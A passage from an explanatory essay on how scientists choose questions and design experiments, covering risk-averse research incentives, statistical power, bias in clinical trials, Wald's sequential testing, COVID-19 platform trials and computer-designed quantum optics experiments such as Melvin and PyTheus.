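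An opposite bias probably makes the cautious strategy look better than it is. The network contains only links that scientists have already found, mostly by searching near popular molecules, so it is likely to have too few of the distant links that a bolder strategy would uncover.

### Why caution pays

In a companion paper, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a sociology journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans looked for a reason scientists would avoid bolder choices even if those choices would serve science better. UChicago Medicine reports that scientists were six times as likely to study a known link between two chemicals as to establish a new one. The ratio stayed stable for 25 years, even as the number of possible new links grew enormously.

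Papers that established new links received more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. Winners of the Nobel and other major prizes introduced new molecules and new links much more often than other scientists. The researchers still concluded that these extra rewards do not make up for the extra risk.

The two findings fit together because citation counts cover only the projects that led to a paper. Suppose a cautious project has a 90% chance of producing a paper that receives ten citations, and a bold one has a 30% chance of producing a paper that receives 25. The bold papers look two and a half times as successful to anyone reading the journals. But a scientist choosing between the projects should expect nine citations from the cautious one and 7.5 from the bold one. If she has a two-year contract and needs a paper to get her next job, the 70% chance that the bold project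 produces no paper matters even more.

The prize winners are weaker evidence that boldness pays. Scientists who took similar risks and failed did not win prizes, so they are missing from that side of the comparison. Some winners may also have become bolder after they had secure positions.

Research Information's *Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?* describes a theoretical argument that researchers would favour safe projects even if they weren't timid and funding agencies were well run. A scientific community wants its members to work hard and take worthwhile risks, but it can see their results more easily than their effort. If it rewarded failed projects generously, some people could do little and blame bad luck. So it rewards success, which encourages effort but also steers people towards projects that reliably succeed. Researchers then take fewer risks than would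 be best for progress, even if risky projects take no more work than safe ones.

James Evans, who co-wrote both network papers, suggests rewarding whole groups, as the industrial laboratory Bell Labs once did, or funding individual scientists instead of particular projects. A scientist with several years of unconditional funding can balance one bold project against several safe ones.

There is also evidence that laboratories handle risk well. *Exploit or Explore?*, an economic study of how large scientific laboratories allocate their resources, finds that they explored extensively, giving up some immediate output to learn which lines of work were promising. In its simulations, the same laboratories produced far fewer papers and citations when they did not explore.

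This doesn't contradict the network results, because the two studies use different standards. If most of the benefit of a new line of research goes to other laboratories, a laboratory can balance exploration and safe work almost perfectly for its own output and still explore less than is good for the field. But the study does count against the idea that scientists don't understand the value of exploring, and it suggests that a cleverer adviser with the same incentives might recommend much the same projects.

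### Familiar genes and familiar targets

He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in three decades of discoveries about how the genes and proteins of baker's yeast interact. Researchers tended to study familiar genes and proteins over new ones, which slowed innovation. However, they also tended to study important ones earlier, and the set of most-studied genes and proteins changed more often than chance would predict.

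For human genes, the best-known analysis is *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, by Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018). They could largely predict how many papers had been published on a human gene from a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what was known about related genes in laboratory animals. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study. If a gene became popular because it suited earlier methods, its popularity is a poor guide to its importance for disease today.

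Still, a much-studied gene comes with antibodies, animal models and earlier results that make the next experiment cheaper and easier to interpret. A laboratory that takes up a neglected gene has to produce some of these first. This is another case where the first laboratory pays for work that mostly benefits later ones.

Drug developers face a more expensive version of the same choice. In a newsletter about uses of AI, Rinesi quotes a network analysis of which proteins drug developers try to target. According to the analysis, developers limit their search by returning to proteins that earlier drugs have targeted, and the new proteins they try tend to interact with heavily studied ones. The analysis reports that its model reproduces the pattern seen in clinical trials, and that a search guided by the network could lead developers to proteins in underexplored regions. Rinesi adds that the caution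 makes sense for each company because trials are very expensive and have many steps.

Scientists also leave many published facts unconnected, which suggests further missed opportunities. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* looks at facts that relate genes, compounds and diseases. For example, one paper reported that the solvent isopropanol increases the expression of a gene called NQO1, and another linked inhibition of this gene to improvement in kidney disease. Together, these facts suggest a possible relation between isopropanol and kidney disease, which a later paper described. Using thousands of such facts, the study lists the connections that researchers could in principle have made, and finds that they have made only a small share of them.

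The study shows how many connections remain untested but not how many are worth testing, so it is weaker evidence of waste than it first appears. When two facts share a gene, a third is possible, but it may be neither true nor useful. A scientist may have ignored a connection because she could see that testing it would lead to nothing useful. A computer can list all the missing connections in a few minutes, but the list helps only if someone can also rank them.

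### What random experiments can reveal

Researchers can test whether habit leads a field astray by comparing habitual experiments with randomly chosen ones. Jia and colleagues did this for chemistry in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (*Nature*, 2019). They studied a way of making metal oxide crystals that uses an amine, a type of nitrogen compound, as a template. Chemists had made most of the reported crystals with a small minority of the available amines.

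The team then ran several hundred reactions with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions. An amine's popularity had no relation to whether the reaction worked. The researchers also trained machine-learning models to predict which reactions would succeed, and those trained on the random reactions did better than those trained on a larger set that people had chosen. A model trained only on habitual experiments has little information about what happens outside them. It may then recommend more of the same, and the results become the training data for the next model.

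In the game that Shields and his co-workers set for professional chemists, the three best conditions also used an unconventional ingredient. But in both cases chemists chose the range for the random tests, so the tests show only that chemists' habits are too narrow within that range.

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) made a much more general case for choosing experiments at random. It simulated a community of scientists who run experiments, form theories about the results and learn from one another. The simulated world consists of several clusters of points in a space with many dimensions, and the points in each cluster are spread in a bell curve. A good theory is a compact description that accounts for points anywhere in this world, including those nobody has measured.

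The simulated scientists differ in how they choose the next experiment:

- Some look for results that confirm their theory.
- Others try to falsify it by running more tests near points where its predictions were badly wrong.
- Others test where theories within the community disagree.
- Others choose at random.

The scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with the most accurate theories of the world. Those who set out to confirm theories, falsify them or settle disagreements ended up with theories that fitted the data they had collected but misrepresented the world as a whole. These scientists would have seemed successful if judged only by their own results.

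A theory leads scientists to run experiments like the ones that produced it. Suppose the possible experiments fall into ten clusters of equal size, and a scientist's first results all come from two of them, so her theory describes only those two. If she looks for confirmation, she returns to them because her theory works there. If she tries to falsify the theory by testing near its largest known errors, she also returns to them, because she knows its errors only where she has measured. Either way, her theory improves only on those two clusters. If she instead chose 30 experiments at random, the chance of missing any given cluster would be only about 4%.

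Cang's test of AI models showed the same trap on a small scale, when random measurements found the hidden peak more often than either model did. A real scientist can't easily tell that she is in the trap because she has no separate view of the truth, but a simulation provides one. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a study of social learning among simulated scientists, measures how well theories fit both the data their holders collected and the true world. It also randomly chooses the number of scientists, how readily they copy successful colleagues, and other settings for each of 2,301 runs. A pattern that holds across these runs is therefore unlikely to depend on one convenient choice of settings.

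But changing the settings does not address the main objection to the 2021 result, which is that its simulated worlds have no hidden mechanisms. Each world is a collection of clusters, and a scientist who finds one cluster learns little about where the others are, so theory has little to offer. Real theories often describe a mechanism that links distant facts. King's robot scientist, for example, chose its tests using a model of such a mechanism.

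The strategies also model only a weak version of theory-led research. A physicist who wants to falsify a theory usually looks for a new prediction to test rather than repeating measurements near the theory's known failures. She prefers a prediction that is far from existing data and whose success would be surprising if the theory were false. A strategy of testing where theories disagree also depends on which theories the community has thought of, as the algorithm in the economists' game does.

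Another objection is that someone has to write the list before anyone can choose from it at random. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a discussion on a statistics blog, describes a researcher who wants to know why people read some kinds of chart better than others. If she starts from theory, she might expect lengths to work better than areas, because earlier experiments found that perceived size is closer to proportional to actual size for lengths than for areas. She then chooses a task, such as judging a proportion or picking the larger of two shapes, and decides which shapes to show.

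A random experimenter could draw the type of chart, the task and the shapes from a list. But whoever writes "length, area, blur" on that list assumes that these are the features that matter, and leaves out the colour of the room and the day of the week. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that every strategy they tested, including random choice, requires a bounded space of experiments. Drawing that boundary is much of the theoretical work in science. We can therefore learn something from the simulation about how to search inside the boundary, but very little about how to draw it.

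The sensible lesson for a laboratory, more modest than the paper's title, is that it is worth running a small share of tests outside what theory recommends, as in the economists' game. If a laboratory sets aside ten tests out of 100 and an unsuspected effect occupies a tenth of the space, it gives up 10% of its planned work for a 65% chance of finding the effect. If the effect occupies a thousandth of the space, the chance falls to about 1%, and the laboratory would probably do better to think harder about where to look.

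### Whether AI widens the range of questions

The largest study of AI use in science so far suggests that AI use is associated with a narrower range of research questions. An AI system might be expected to suggest bolder and more varied questions, because it has no career to protect and can read far more widely than any scientist. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI.

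To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the "diameter" of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

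Hao and his co-workers examined why AI use clusters in some topics. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders explained almost none of the pattern. The availability of data mattered much more. Scientists use AI where large datasets already exist, which leaves out questions with scarce data, such as how some natural phenomena began.

They also have a strong personal reason to do so. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Scientists who were already productive may be more likely to take up AI, although the difference persisted among scientists with similar early careers. If the rewards are even partly due to AI, they add to the existing incentive to work on safe and popular questions.

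A second measurement is how much researchers build on one another's work. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and his colleagues call this "lonely crowds" around popular topics, and think it leads to more overlapping research. They found that pairs of papers that cite the same work but not each other are usually further apart in subject than pairs that do cite each other, but the closest non-citing pairs are much closer than the closest citing pairs. This could mean that some groups duplicate work without knowing it, but the full sample contained about ten times as many non-citing pairs, and the closest pairs in a larger set tend to be closer anyway.

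According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but the researchers compared AI papers with other papers and didn't follow the same field before and after adoption. The total range would shrink only if scientists left other topics to write the AI papers, rather than writing them in addition to their usual work. The researchers accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Papers that share any method may also look alike because their abstracts use the same terms. It would be useful to compare AI with another popular tool, such as gene sequencing, because papers that use it might cluster just as much.

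The kind of AI matters too. Support vector machines and convolutional neural networks were among the most common methods in these papers. Both learn to classify or predict from large sets of examples, so they naturally attract people to questions with plenty of data. A modern language model can suggest an experiment on a subject with almost no data, so it need not have the same effect. The researchers found a similar pattern in papers from the generative AI period, 2023 onwards, but call this evidence preliminary.

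There are good reasons to think AI could widen the search if people used it to do so. In *A crowded frontier*, Evans argues that the rapid spread of new results has crowded scientists onto the same frontier, where they imagine the same combinations of ideas and methods. Computers that map the literature could point to combinations nobody has tried. The drug-target analysis that Rinesi quotes proposes a search of this kind. Co-Scientist's liver drugs and GPT-5's cloning protocol show that AI can make unusual suggestions, but these are single successes that the companies chose to publicise.

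AI suggestions can improve each laboratory's choice of question and still narrow the range a field tests, if every laboratory receives the same suggestions. Suppose ten laboratories each pick one of 100 equally promising questions. If they pick independently and at random, they cover between nine and ten different questions on average. If they all ask the same AI model for the best question and get the same answer, they cover only one.

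The problem in this example is easy to reduce because the questions are equally promising. If each of the ten laboratories asks the model for its 20 best questions and picks one at random, together they cover about eight different questions. When the top question is much better than the rest, a laboratory that chooses another has to work on a less promising question, and it has the same reason as before to leave the risk to others.

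## Sample size, controls and when to stop

After choosing a question, a laboratory has to decide how many subjects to study, what to compare them with and when to stop. Statisticians worked out good ways to make these decisions long ago, and published papers usually give the sample size and at least some of the experimental methods. It is therefore easier to measure how far practice falls short in these decisions than in the choice of question.

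### How many subjects are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. "Detects" normally means that the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, so that a difference this large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. To compare two equal groups, they need about this many subjects in each:

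*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires 63 subjects per group, or 126 in all. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many subjects.

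Suppose a researcher uses 15 subjects per group instead. Her power falls to about 26%, so she will miss the effect roughly three times in four. When she does detect it, she will overestimate it, because with groups this small only an observed difference of at least 0.75 standard deviations reaches significance, and the true difference is 0.5. Her significant results would average nearly twice the true effect. If she used such an estimate to plan a follow-up study, the formula would give about 17 subjects per group, and she would probably miss the effect.

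Low power also makes a significant result less trustworthy. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the standard formula for the share of significant results that reflect real effects. The table applies it to a field where one in five of the effects that researchers test is real:

| | 63 per group | 15 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 80% | 26% |
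| Share of significant results that are real | 80% | 57% |
| Expected information from the study | 0.35 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Expected information per 100 subjects | 0.28 bits | 0.16 bits |

The last two rows measure only what a reader learns from being told whether the result was significant. By that measure, the small study has a design efficiency of about 0.6 relative to the large one, a smaller loss than one would expect from the power figures. If four laboratories each ran a small study of the same effect and published all their data, anyone could pool the results and learn nearly as much as from a single large study. The loss is serious when laboratories publish only their significant results, because the pooled data then exaggerate the effect too.

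### Power in published research

The best-known survey of statistical power is *Power failure* (2013), by Button, Ioannidis and colleagues. It used 49 neuroscience meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The researchers treated each combined estimate as the true effect and calculated how likely a typical study was to detect it. The median probability was 21%.

Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, went back to the same data and calculated the power of all 730 individual studies. Their median was 23%, but it varied widely between types of research:

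| Type of study | Number of studies | Median power |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate genes | 234 | 11% |
| Treatment trials | 145 | 20% |
| Brain imaging | 65 | 32% |
| Neurochemistry | 50 | 47% |
| Psychology | 198 | 50% |

Even within most of these types, some studies had excellent power and others had almost none. The low estimates are also partly due to how power was measured. If a meta-analysis finds an effect close to zero, every study in it has an estimated power close to 5%, however well designed. Excluding the meta-analyses that found no significant effect raises the median power to 30%. Researchers looking for the effects of single genes could not have known in advance how small those effects would be, so it is a little unfair to judge their sample sizes by what the field learned later.

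Low power also occurs outside neuroscience. Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2017), in *Low statistical power in biomedical science*, applied a similar method to studies that link biological, environmental or cognitive factors to disease. About half had power of 20% or less.

Researchers can also avoid hindsight by calculating each study's power to detect an effect of a fixed size. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* did this for 3,801 recent articles, mostly in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median power was 12% for small effects, 46% for medium ones and 78% for large ones, according to the corrected figures that Szucs and Ioannidis (2021) published in *Correction*. The psychologist Jacob Cohen made the same kind of calculation for 70 studies in 1962 and found averages of 18%, 48% and 83%, according to *An investigation of the false discovery rate and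 the misinterpretation of p-values*. Power had not improved in half a century, although computers had made it trivial to calculate.

### Controls that cost almost nothing

A larger sample usually costs more, so a laboratory may only be able to afford a small one. Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping methods that keep a comparison fair, such as allocating subjects to groups at random and blinding. In a blinded study, patients, staff or the people who measure the outcome don't know who received the treatment.

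Suppose a drug does nothing, but a technician who knows which mice received it scores them 0.3 standard deviations healthier than the controls. With 63 mice per group, the researchers will report a significant benefit about 39% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the scoring were unbiased. With 500 per group, they will report one almost every time, because adding mice reduces the noise but not the bias. Hiding the group labels from the technician would have prevented the bias at very little cost.

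Many laboratories have not taken such steps. In a 2009 survey of published animal research, Carol Kilkenny and her colleagues found that 87% of papers did not report random allocation and 86% did not report blinding. Some laboratories may have done both without saying so.

Clinical trials have had closer scrutiny. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, rates trials for risk of bias, meaning features that could push the result away from the truth. Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerating bad health research*, collected these ratings for 1,640 randomised trials from 84 countries. Reviewers had rated the risk of bias as high in 62% of the trials, unclear in 30% and low in 8%. More than half of the participants were in high-risk trials, which together cost somewhere between £726 million and £8 billion.

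A trial gets a high rating if at least one aspect of it was at high risk. It can still reach the right answer, so these figures do not measure waste, and other evidence can sometimes show whether the answer was right. Ratings also depend on who makes them. Daly, Treweek and colleagues reassessed 140 of the trials, all from Britain, Ireland and Canada, in *Tolerating bad health research (part 2)* (2025), and changed almost half of the ratings for blinding. The share at low risk rose from 9% to 16%, but the main finding held because the share at high risk stayed at about 55%.

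The evidence on whether trials are getting better is mixed. In the sample that Daly and colleagues reassessed, the share of trials at high risk of bias rose from 43% in the 1990s to 70% in 2010 to 2021. Older papers often describe their methods too vaguely to rate, so some of this rise may reflect better reporting. *A systematic review considering the risk of bias in orthodontic RCTs* found the opposite trend in 1,231 trials of dental braces and similar treatments. The share at low risk rose from 0.5% of trials before 2011 to 23.4% of those from 2017 to 2024, although 67.6% of the trials in the later period were still at high risk.

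The most useful study of how much trials could gain from better design is *Avoidable waste of research related to inadequate methods in clinical trials* (Yordanov, Dechartres and colleagues, 2015). It proposed changes for each problem in 142 trials with a confirmed high risk of bias, and a panel of experts then judged how easy and how expensive the changes would have been. Some adjustment was possible in 136 of the trials, and an easy one at little or no cost was possible in 71. But the easy adjustments would have removed every risk of bias in only 17 of the 142 trials (12%).

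Yordanov and colleagues also give a much higher estimate of 42%, which allows for trials that reported too little to judge. That estimate relies on statistical guesses about how those trials would have scored, so the 12% is a firmer count, though it is probably too low. The most common fault was leaving some patients out of the analysis, which Pirosca and colleagues say affected 50 of the 142. This is easy to avoid. A lack of blinding when patients report their own symptoms is harder to fix, and full blinding is impossible for some treatments, such as psychotherapy.

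### How many trials inform doctors

A trial can be free of bias and still be useless, for instance because too few patients enrol or because doctors already know the answer. Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice*, followed 125 trials of treatment or prevention in heart disease, diabetes and lung cancer. All of them began in 2009 or 2010, so they had at least nine years to finish and influence practice. The researchers checked four conditions in sequence and dropped a trial at the first one it failed:

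| Condition | Trials that failed | Trials remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled enough patients and finished in reasonable time | 35 | 90 |
| Reported its main results | 9 | 81 |
| Cited in a high-quality review or guideline | 18 | 63 |
| Low enough risk of bias | 30 | 33 |

Only 33 trials (26.4%) met all four conditions. Better controls could have nearly doubled the number of informative trials in this group, to 63, if every trial that reached the last check had passed it. The trials that failed earlier had other problems. For example, 21 of the 35 in the first row enrolled less than 85% of the planned number of patients. A designer with a more realistic enrollment forecast might have added hospitals or dropped the trial before it began.

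The informative trials were much larger than the rest and enrolled 67% of the patients. Making every trial informative would multiply the useful output by 3.8 if trials are the scarce resource, but by only 1.5 if patients are.

The four checks are also rough. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a large trial of drugs that prevent blood clots after patients receive a stent. It failed the check for bias but has had an important influence on treatment. Still, *Investigator initiated trials versus industry sponsored trials* found a similar proportion by a simpler measure. Of the 691 trials it followed, 45% appeared in systematic reviews and 26% in guidelines.

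### The best possible rule for stopping

Most studies fix their sample size in advance, which wastes subjects when the answer becomes clear early. But if a researcher checks the data as they arrive and stops at the first significant result, she is more likely to get a false positive. When there is no real effect and she tests at the 5% level each time, her chance of a false positive is about 14% with five looks and about 19% with ten.

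During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule that lets a researcher check the results after every observation without raising the error rate. She first states two hypotheses, such as "the drug has no effect" and "the drug improves the score by δ". After each observation, she calculates how many times more probable all the data so far would be under the second hypothesis than under the first. For error rates of 5% in each direction, she stops and accepts the second hypothesis if this ratio reaches 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), stops and accepts the first if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise makes another observation.

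The saving is easy to calculate for measurements that follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ. The table gives sample sizes in units of (σ/δ)², so that it applies to an effect of any size:

| Error rate in each direction | Fixed sample | Average with Wald's rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 21.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 38.2 | 13.8 | 2.8 |

Take a trial that enrols patients in pairs, one on the drug and one on a placebo, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. At 5% error rates it needs 87 pairs with a fixed sample and about 42 on average with Wald's rule. (Both numbers assume 95% power, which is why the fixed sample is larger than the 63 per group in the earlier example.)

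In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test of two such hypotheses with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The exact optimum is therefore known here, which is unusual. A study with a fixed sample and 5% error rates has a design efficiency of about 0.49, so a person or a machine could at most roughly double its yield by changing when it stops. The possible gain is larger with stricter error rates, but for bell-curve data with equal error rates it never reaches a factor of four.

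Most real studies can gain less than this. If the true effect lies halfway between the two hypotheses, Wald's rule needs 8.7 units on average at 5% error rates, and an unlucky run can last longer than the fixed design. Delay is often a bigger problem. If a trial enrols ten pairs of patients a month and each outcome takes six months to appear, 60 more pairs will have joined by the time the first 42 have results, so the saving is lost. Trial designers commonly compromise by planning a few looks at the data, with a stricter threshold at each one. This keeps the error rate down and still lets them stop early when an effect is large.

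### Small trials and large ones in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers working on the same problem at the same time designed trials of widely varying quality. In January 2021 Janet Woodcock, who led the American government's work on treatments, said that only 5% of more than 400 trials under way worldwide were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer (*Where Are the Therapeutics to Combat COVID-19*, Applied Clinical Trials). She also expected about 6% of trial arms, the groups of patients who each receive a particular treatment, to produce usable data (*COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*, Pink Sheet).

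Most of the COVID-19 trials were far too small. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, if 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter. The median planned size, even among randomised trials, was 134 patients. A trial with 134 patients in each of two arms would have had only about a 19% chance of detecting that effect. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found a median target of 100 participants.

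Researchers also duplicated one another's work. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* counted 562 randomised trials in an American registry in June 2020, of which 132 were testing the malaria drugs chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine. At 100 patients each, those 132 trials would have enrolled about 13,000 people.

The British RECOVERY trial needed fewer than 5,000 patients to show that hydroxychloroquine did not help people in hospital with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on the drug had died, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. RECOVERY opened in March 2020, and by June it had also shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saves lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to the steroid, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care. A trial with two equal groups would need about 3,700 patients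 in each to detect a difference that small with 80% power, so no trial of 100 people had a realistic chance of finding it.

RECOVERY was a platform trial, in which one organisation tests several treatments against a shared control group and can add or drop treatments as it goes. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 1,000 patients per group would take 8,000 patients. With a shared control group, researchers could get the same precision from as few as 4,500 patients by making the control group twice as large as each drug group. RECOVERY used this two-to-one ratio in the comparisons above.

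The team also chose not to use a placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was receiving which drug. That knowledge can hardly influence whether someone records a death, though a strict reviewer could still mark the trial down for it. Giving up blinding and keeping the paperwork short let busy hospitals enrol thousands of patients.

REMAP-CAP, an international platform trial in intensive care, made more use of adaptive design. It had started before the pandemic as a study of pneumonia, so it already had a protocol and a network of hospitals. Its statistical model was updated as results came in, and a treatment could be declared effective once the model gave it more than a 99% probability of benefit. The arthritis drug tocilizumab reached that threshold after a comparison of about 350 treated patients with about 400 controls. In hospital, 28% of the treated patients and 36% of the controls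 died.

RECOVERY later tested tocilizumab on more than 4,000 patients and found a smaller benefit, with 31% dying on the drug and 35% without it. The difference may be partly because the two trials treated different kinds of patient, but trials that stop as soon as their results look good also tend to overestimate the benefit. REMAP-CAP gave doctors an answer sooner, though its estimate of the benefit was less precise than RECOVERY's.

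### Missing knowledge or missing incentives

The designers of these trials used methods that any trial statistician could have explained before the pandemic. Many studies are far from optimal, so there is still much to gain from better design. But researchers have known the remedies for decades, and more intelligence may not help people who know them and don't use them.

One reason for not using it is that small studies are good for careers. Suppose a scientist has about 120 subjects and works in a field where one in five tested effects is real, with a size of half a standard deviation. If she puts all her subjects into one study, she can expect 0.20 significant results. If she runs four studies of different effects, with 15 subjects per group, she can expect 0.37, almost twice as many. About 43% of the significant results from the small studies will be false, against 20% for the large study,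 but she can still publish them.

Journals do little to correct this. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* reports that in neuroscience, a study's power is unrelated to the rank of the journal that publishes it. In psychology and cognitive neuroscience, higher-ranking journals tend to publish studies with lower power.

Money and organisation matter as well. In the group that Hutchinson and colleagues followed, 50% of the trials with industry sponsors were informative, but only 6% of the others. Drug companies can pay for large trials and professional statisticians, and they have to satisfy a regulator. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the researchers left out drugs that never won approval, and a trial of a successful drug is more likely to end up in a guideline. Even so, a gap this wide does not suggest that academic doctors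 and company doctors differ mainly in how well they think. During the pandemic, Woodcock complained that trials were competing for patients at major medical centres while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join, a problem that a better protocol at a single hospital would not have solved.

Lack of knowledge is still part of the explanation, since a method familiar to statisticians can be unknown to the surgeon planning a trial. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* names poor understanding of trial methods as a major obstacle. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* found that about half of the published trials it examined had at least one aspect at high or unclear risk of bias, most often in how they allocated patients to groups. It suggests that clinical departments often run such trials without a statistician.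 AI could plausibly fill this gap, unlike a shortage of patients, because a language model can check a protocol at any hour for almost nothing.

The closest existing evidence is about help from human experts. Daly and colleagues expected to find less bias in trials that had a statistician or the support of a specialist trials unit. Only 45 of their 140 trials reported statistical support and 20 reported help from a unit, too few to tell whether either affected bias. They still recommend that every trial have both.

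None of these surveys tested an AI tool. A test should measure whether researchers change their protocols after an AI review, because showing that a model can spot flaws isn't enough when human statisticians can spot them too. A funder could give an AI review to a random half of its applicants, then compare the sample sizes, controls and stopping rules of the studies that the two halves ran. The reviews would probably lead to easy repairs, such as keeping every patient in the analysis. Advice alone seems less likely to persuade a laboratory with money for 30 mice to use 126.

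AI might achieve more if funders and ethics committees used it, because they can refuse a bad study. Pirosca and colleagues propose that these bodies ask for a completed risk-of-bias assessment before they approve a trial. These assessments currently take scarce expert time, but an AI system could complete one for every application and flag any trial too small to answer its question. The committee would still have to be willing to reject a colleague's study, or to tell ten applicants to combine theirs into one.

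## Designing the apparatus by computer

The experimenters described so far mostly used equipment they already had, but the apparatus is also part of experimental design. In physics, it may limit what a whole field can measure for decades. Computers are well suited to designing instruments because a program can simulate one before anyone pays to build it.

### Parts, simulator, score and search

A program that designs an instrument needs four things:

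1. a list of parts, with limits such as the longest allowed distance between two mirrors;
2. a simulator that predicts how any arrangement of the parts would perform;
3. a score that turns the prediction into a single number;
4. a search method that proposes arrangements and uses the scores to find better ones.

Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*, write the task in roughly this form:

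best design = the ψ that minimises the average over *x* of R(F(*x*, ψ))

Here ψ (psi) is the design, *x* is the input to the apparatus (such as a stream of particles), F is the simulator, and R is the score, where lower is better. The average matters because a detector has to work for the whole stream, not just one particle.

People still choose the parts, write the physics into the simulator and decide what counts as good performance. After the program finishes, they have to work out why its design works and then build it.

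### Melvin

In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student at the University of Vienna, wanted to produce a particular state of three entangled photons. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measurements on them are linked even when they are far apart. Each photon could have any of three values for how its light wave twists, and in the simplest version all three photons would match. Krenn and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard without finding a set-up that would produce this state, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, inspired by IBM software that invented recipes. He left it running overnight, and by morning it had generated a proposed set-up.

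*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) explains how Melvin works. Melvin starts with two crystals that emit photons in pairs, and places standard parts such as beam splitters and holograms at random along six light paths. This allows about 10¹⁵ arrangements. For each one it tries, Melvin calculates the resulting quantum state and checks it against criteria the physicists set. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found 51 experiments that each produced a different kind of entanglement.

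Melvin also keeps useful groups of parts and treats each group as a new part. In a second set of problems, this allowed the program to find all four target transformations within eight hours in each of ten trials. Without it, the program failed to find two of the four in 250 hours.

Krenn's adviser Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, liked the overnight proposal but noticed that it was lopsided, although the state they wanted was symmetric. As Krenn remembers it, Zeilinger thought the group had missed the design because "we were biased in some way". The lopsidedness lets the physicists recognise and discard events that would spoil the result, in which one crystal emits both pairs of photons. In 50 of the 51 experiments, one of the four photon paths never mixes with the others. If the crystal that emits both pairs doesn't feed this separate path, no photon arrives there. If it does,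 two photons go down that path and only two remain for the other three detectors. The four detectors can't all fire in either case.

It took another four years to get the experiment to work, so the program shortened only the first stage. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, thinks Melvin contributed speed more than insight. He told Quanta Magazine, "I felt we could have come up with it as well. But we didn't."

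Nobody can rerun the group's search without Melvin to see whether he is right. But the necessary parts were familiar, and specialists had spent months on the problem without result, which is a loss whether the cause was bias or a lack of time. The example also favors the program, because Krenn turned to it on a problem that work at the blackboard had failed to solve. He says that such work usually produces an answer, and most of his colleagues went back to it afterwards.

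PyTheus, a later program from Krenn's team, allows a more direct comparison. In 1993, Zeilinger and his colleagues had designed an experiment that entangles two photons that have never interacted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that PyTheus found a simpler arrangement for this by borrowing from a separate area of optics. Krenn was at first convinced it was wrong. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, and it worked. A leading specialist's design had therefore left room for improvement for about 30 years, although we can't tell from the word "simpler" how much money or time the new version would save.

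Krenn also misjudged what was possible. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he recalls expecting one search to produce entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, because he assumed that each photon source would emit one pair. The search led to a result that physicists had thought impossible, and connected entanglement with an existing optical technique for the first time.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

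Krenn next applied the approach to a much larger instrument. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole collisions. Each observatory sends laser light along two arms four kilometres long and measures changes in their length smaller than the width of a proton.

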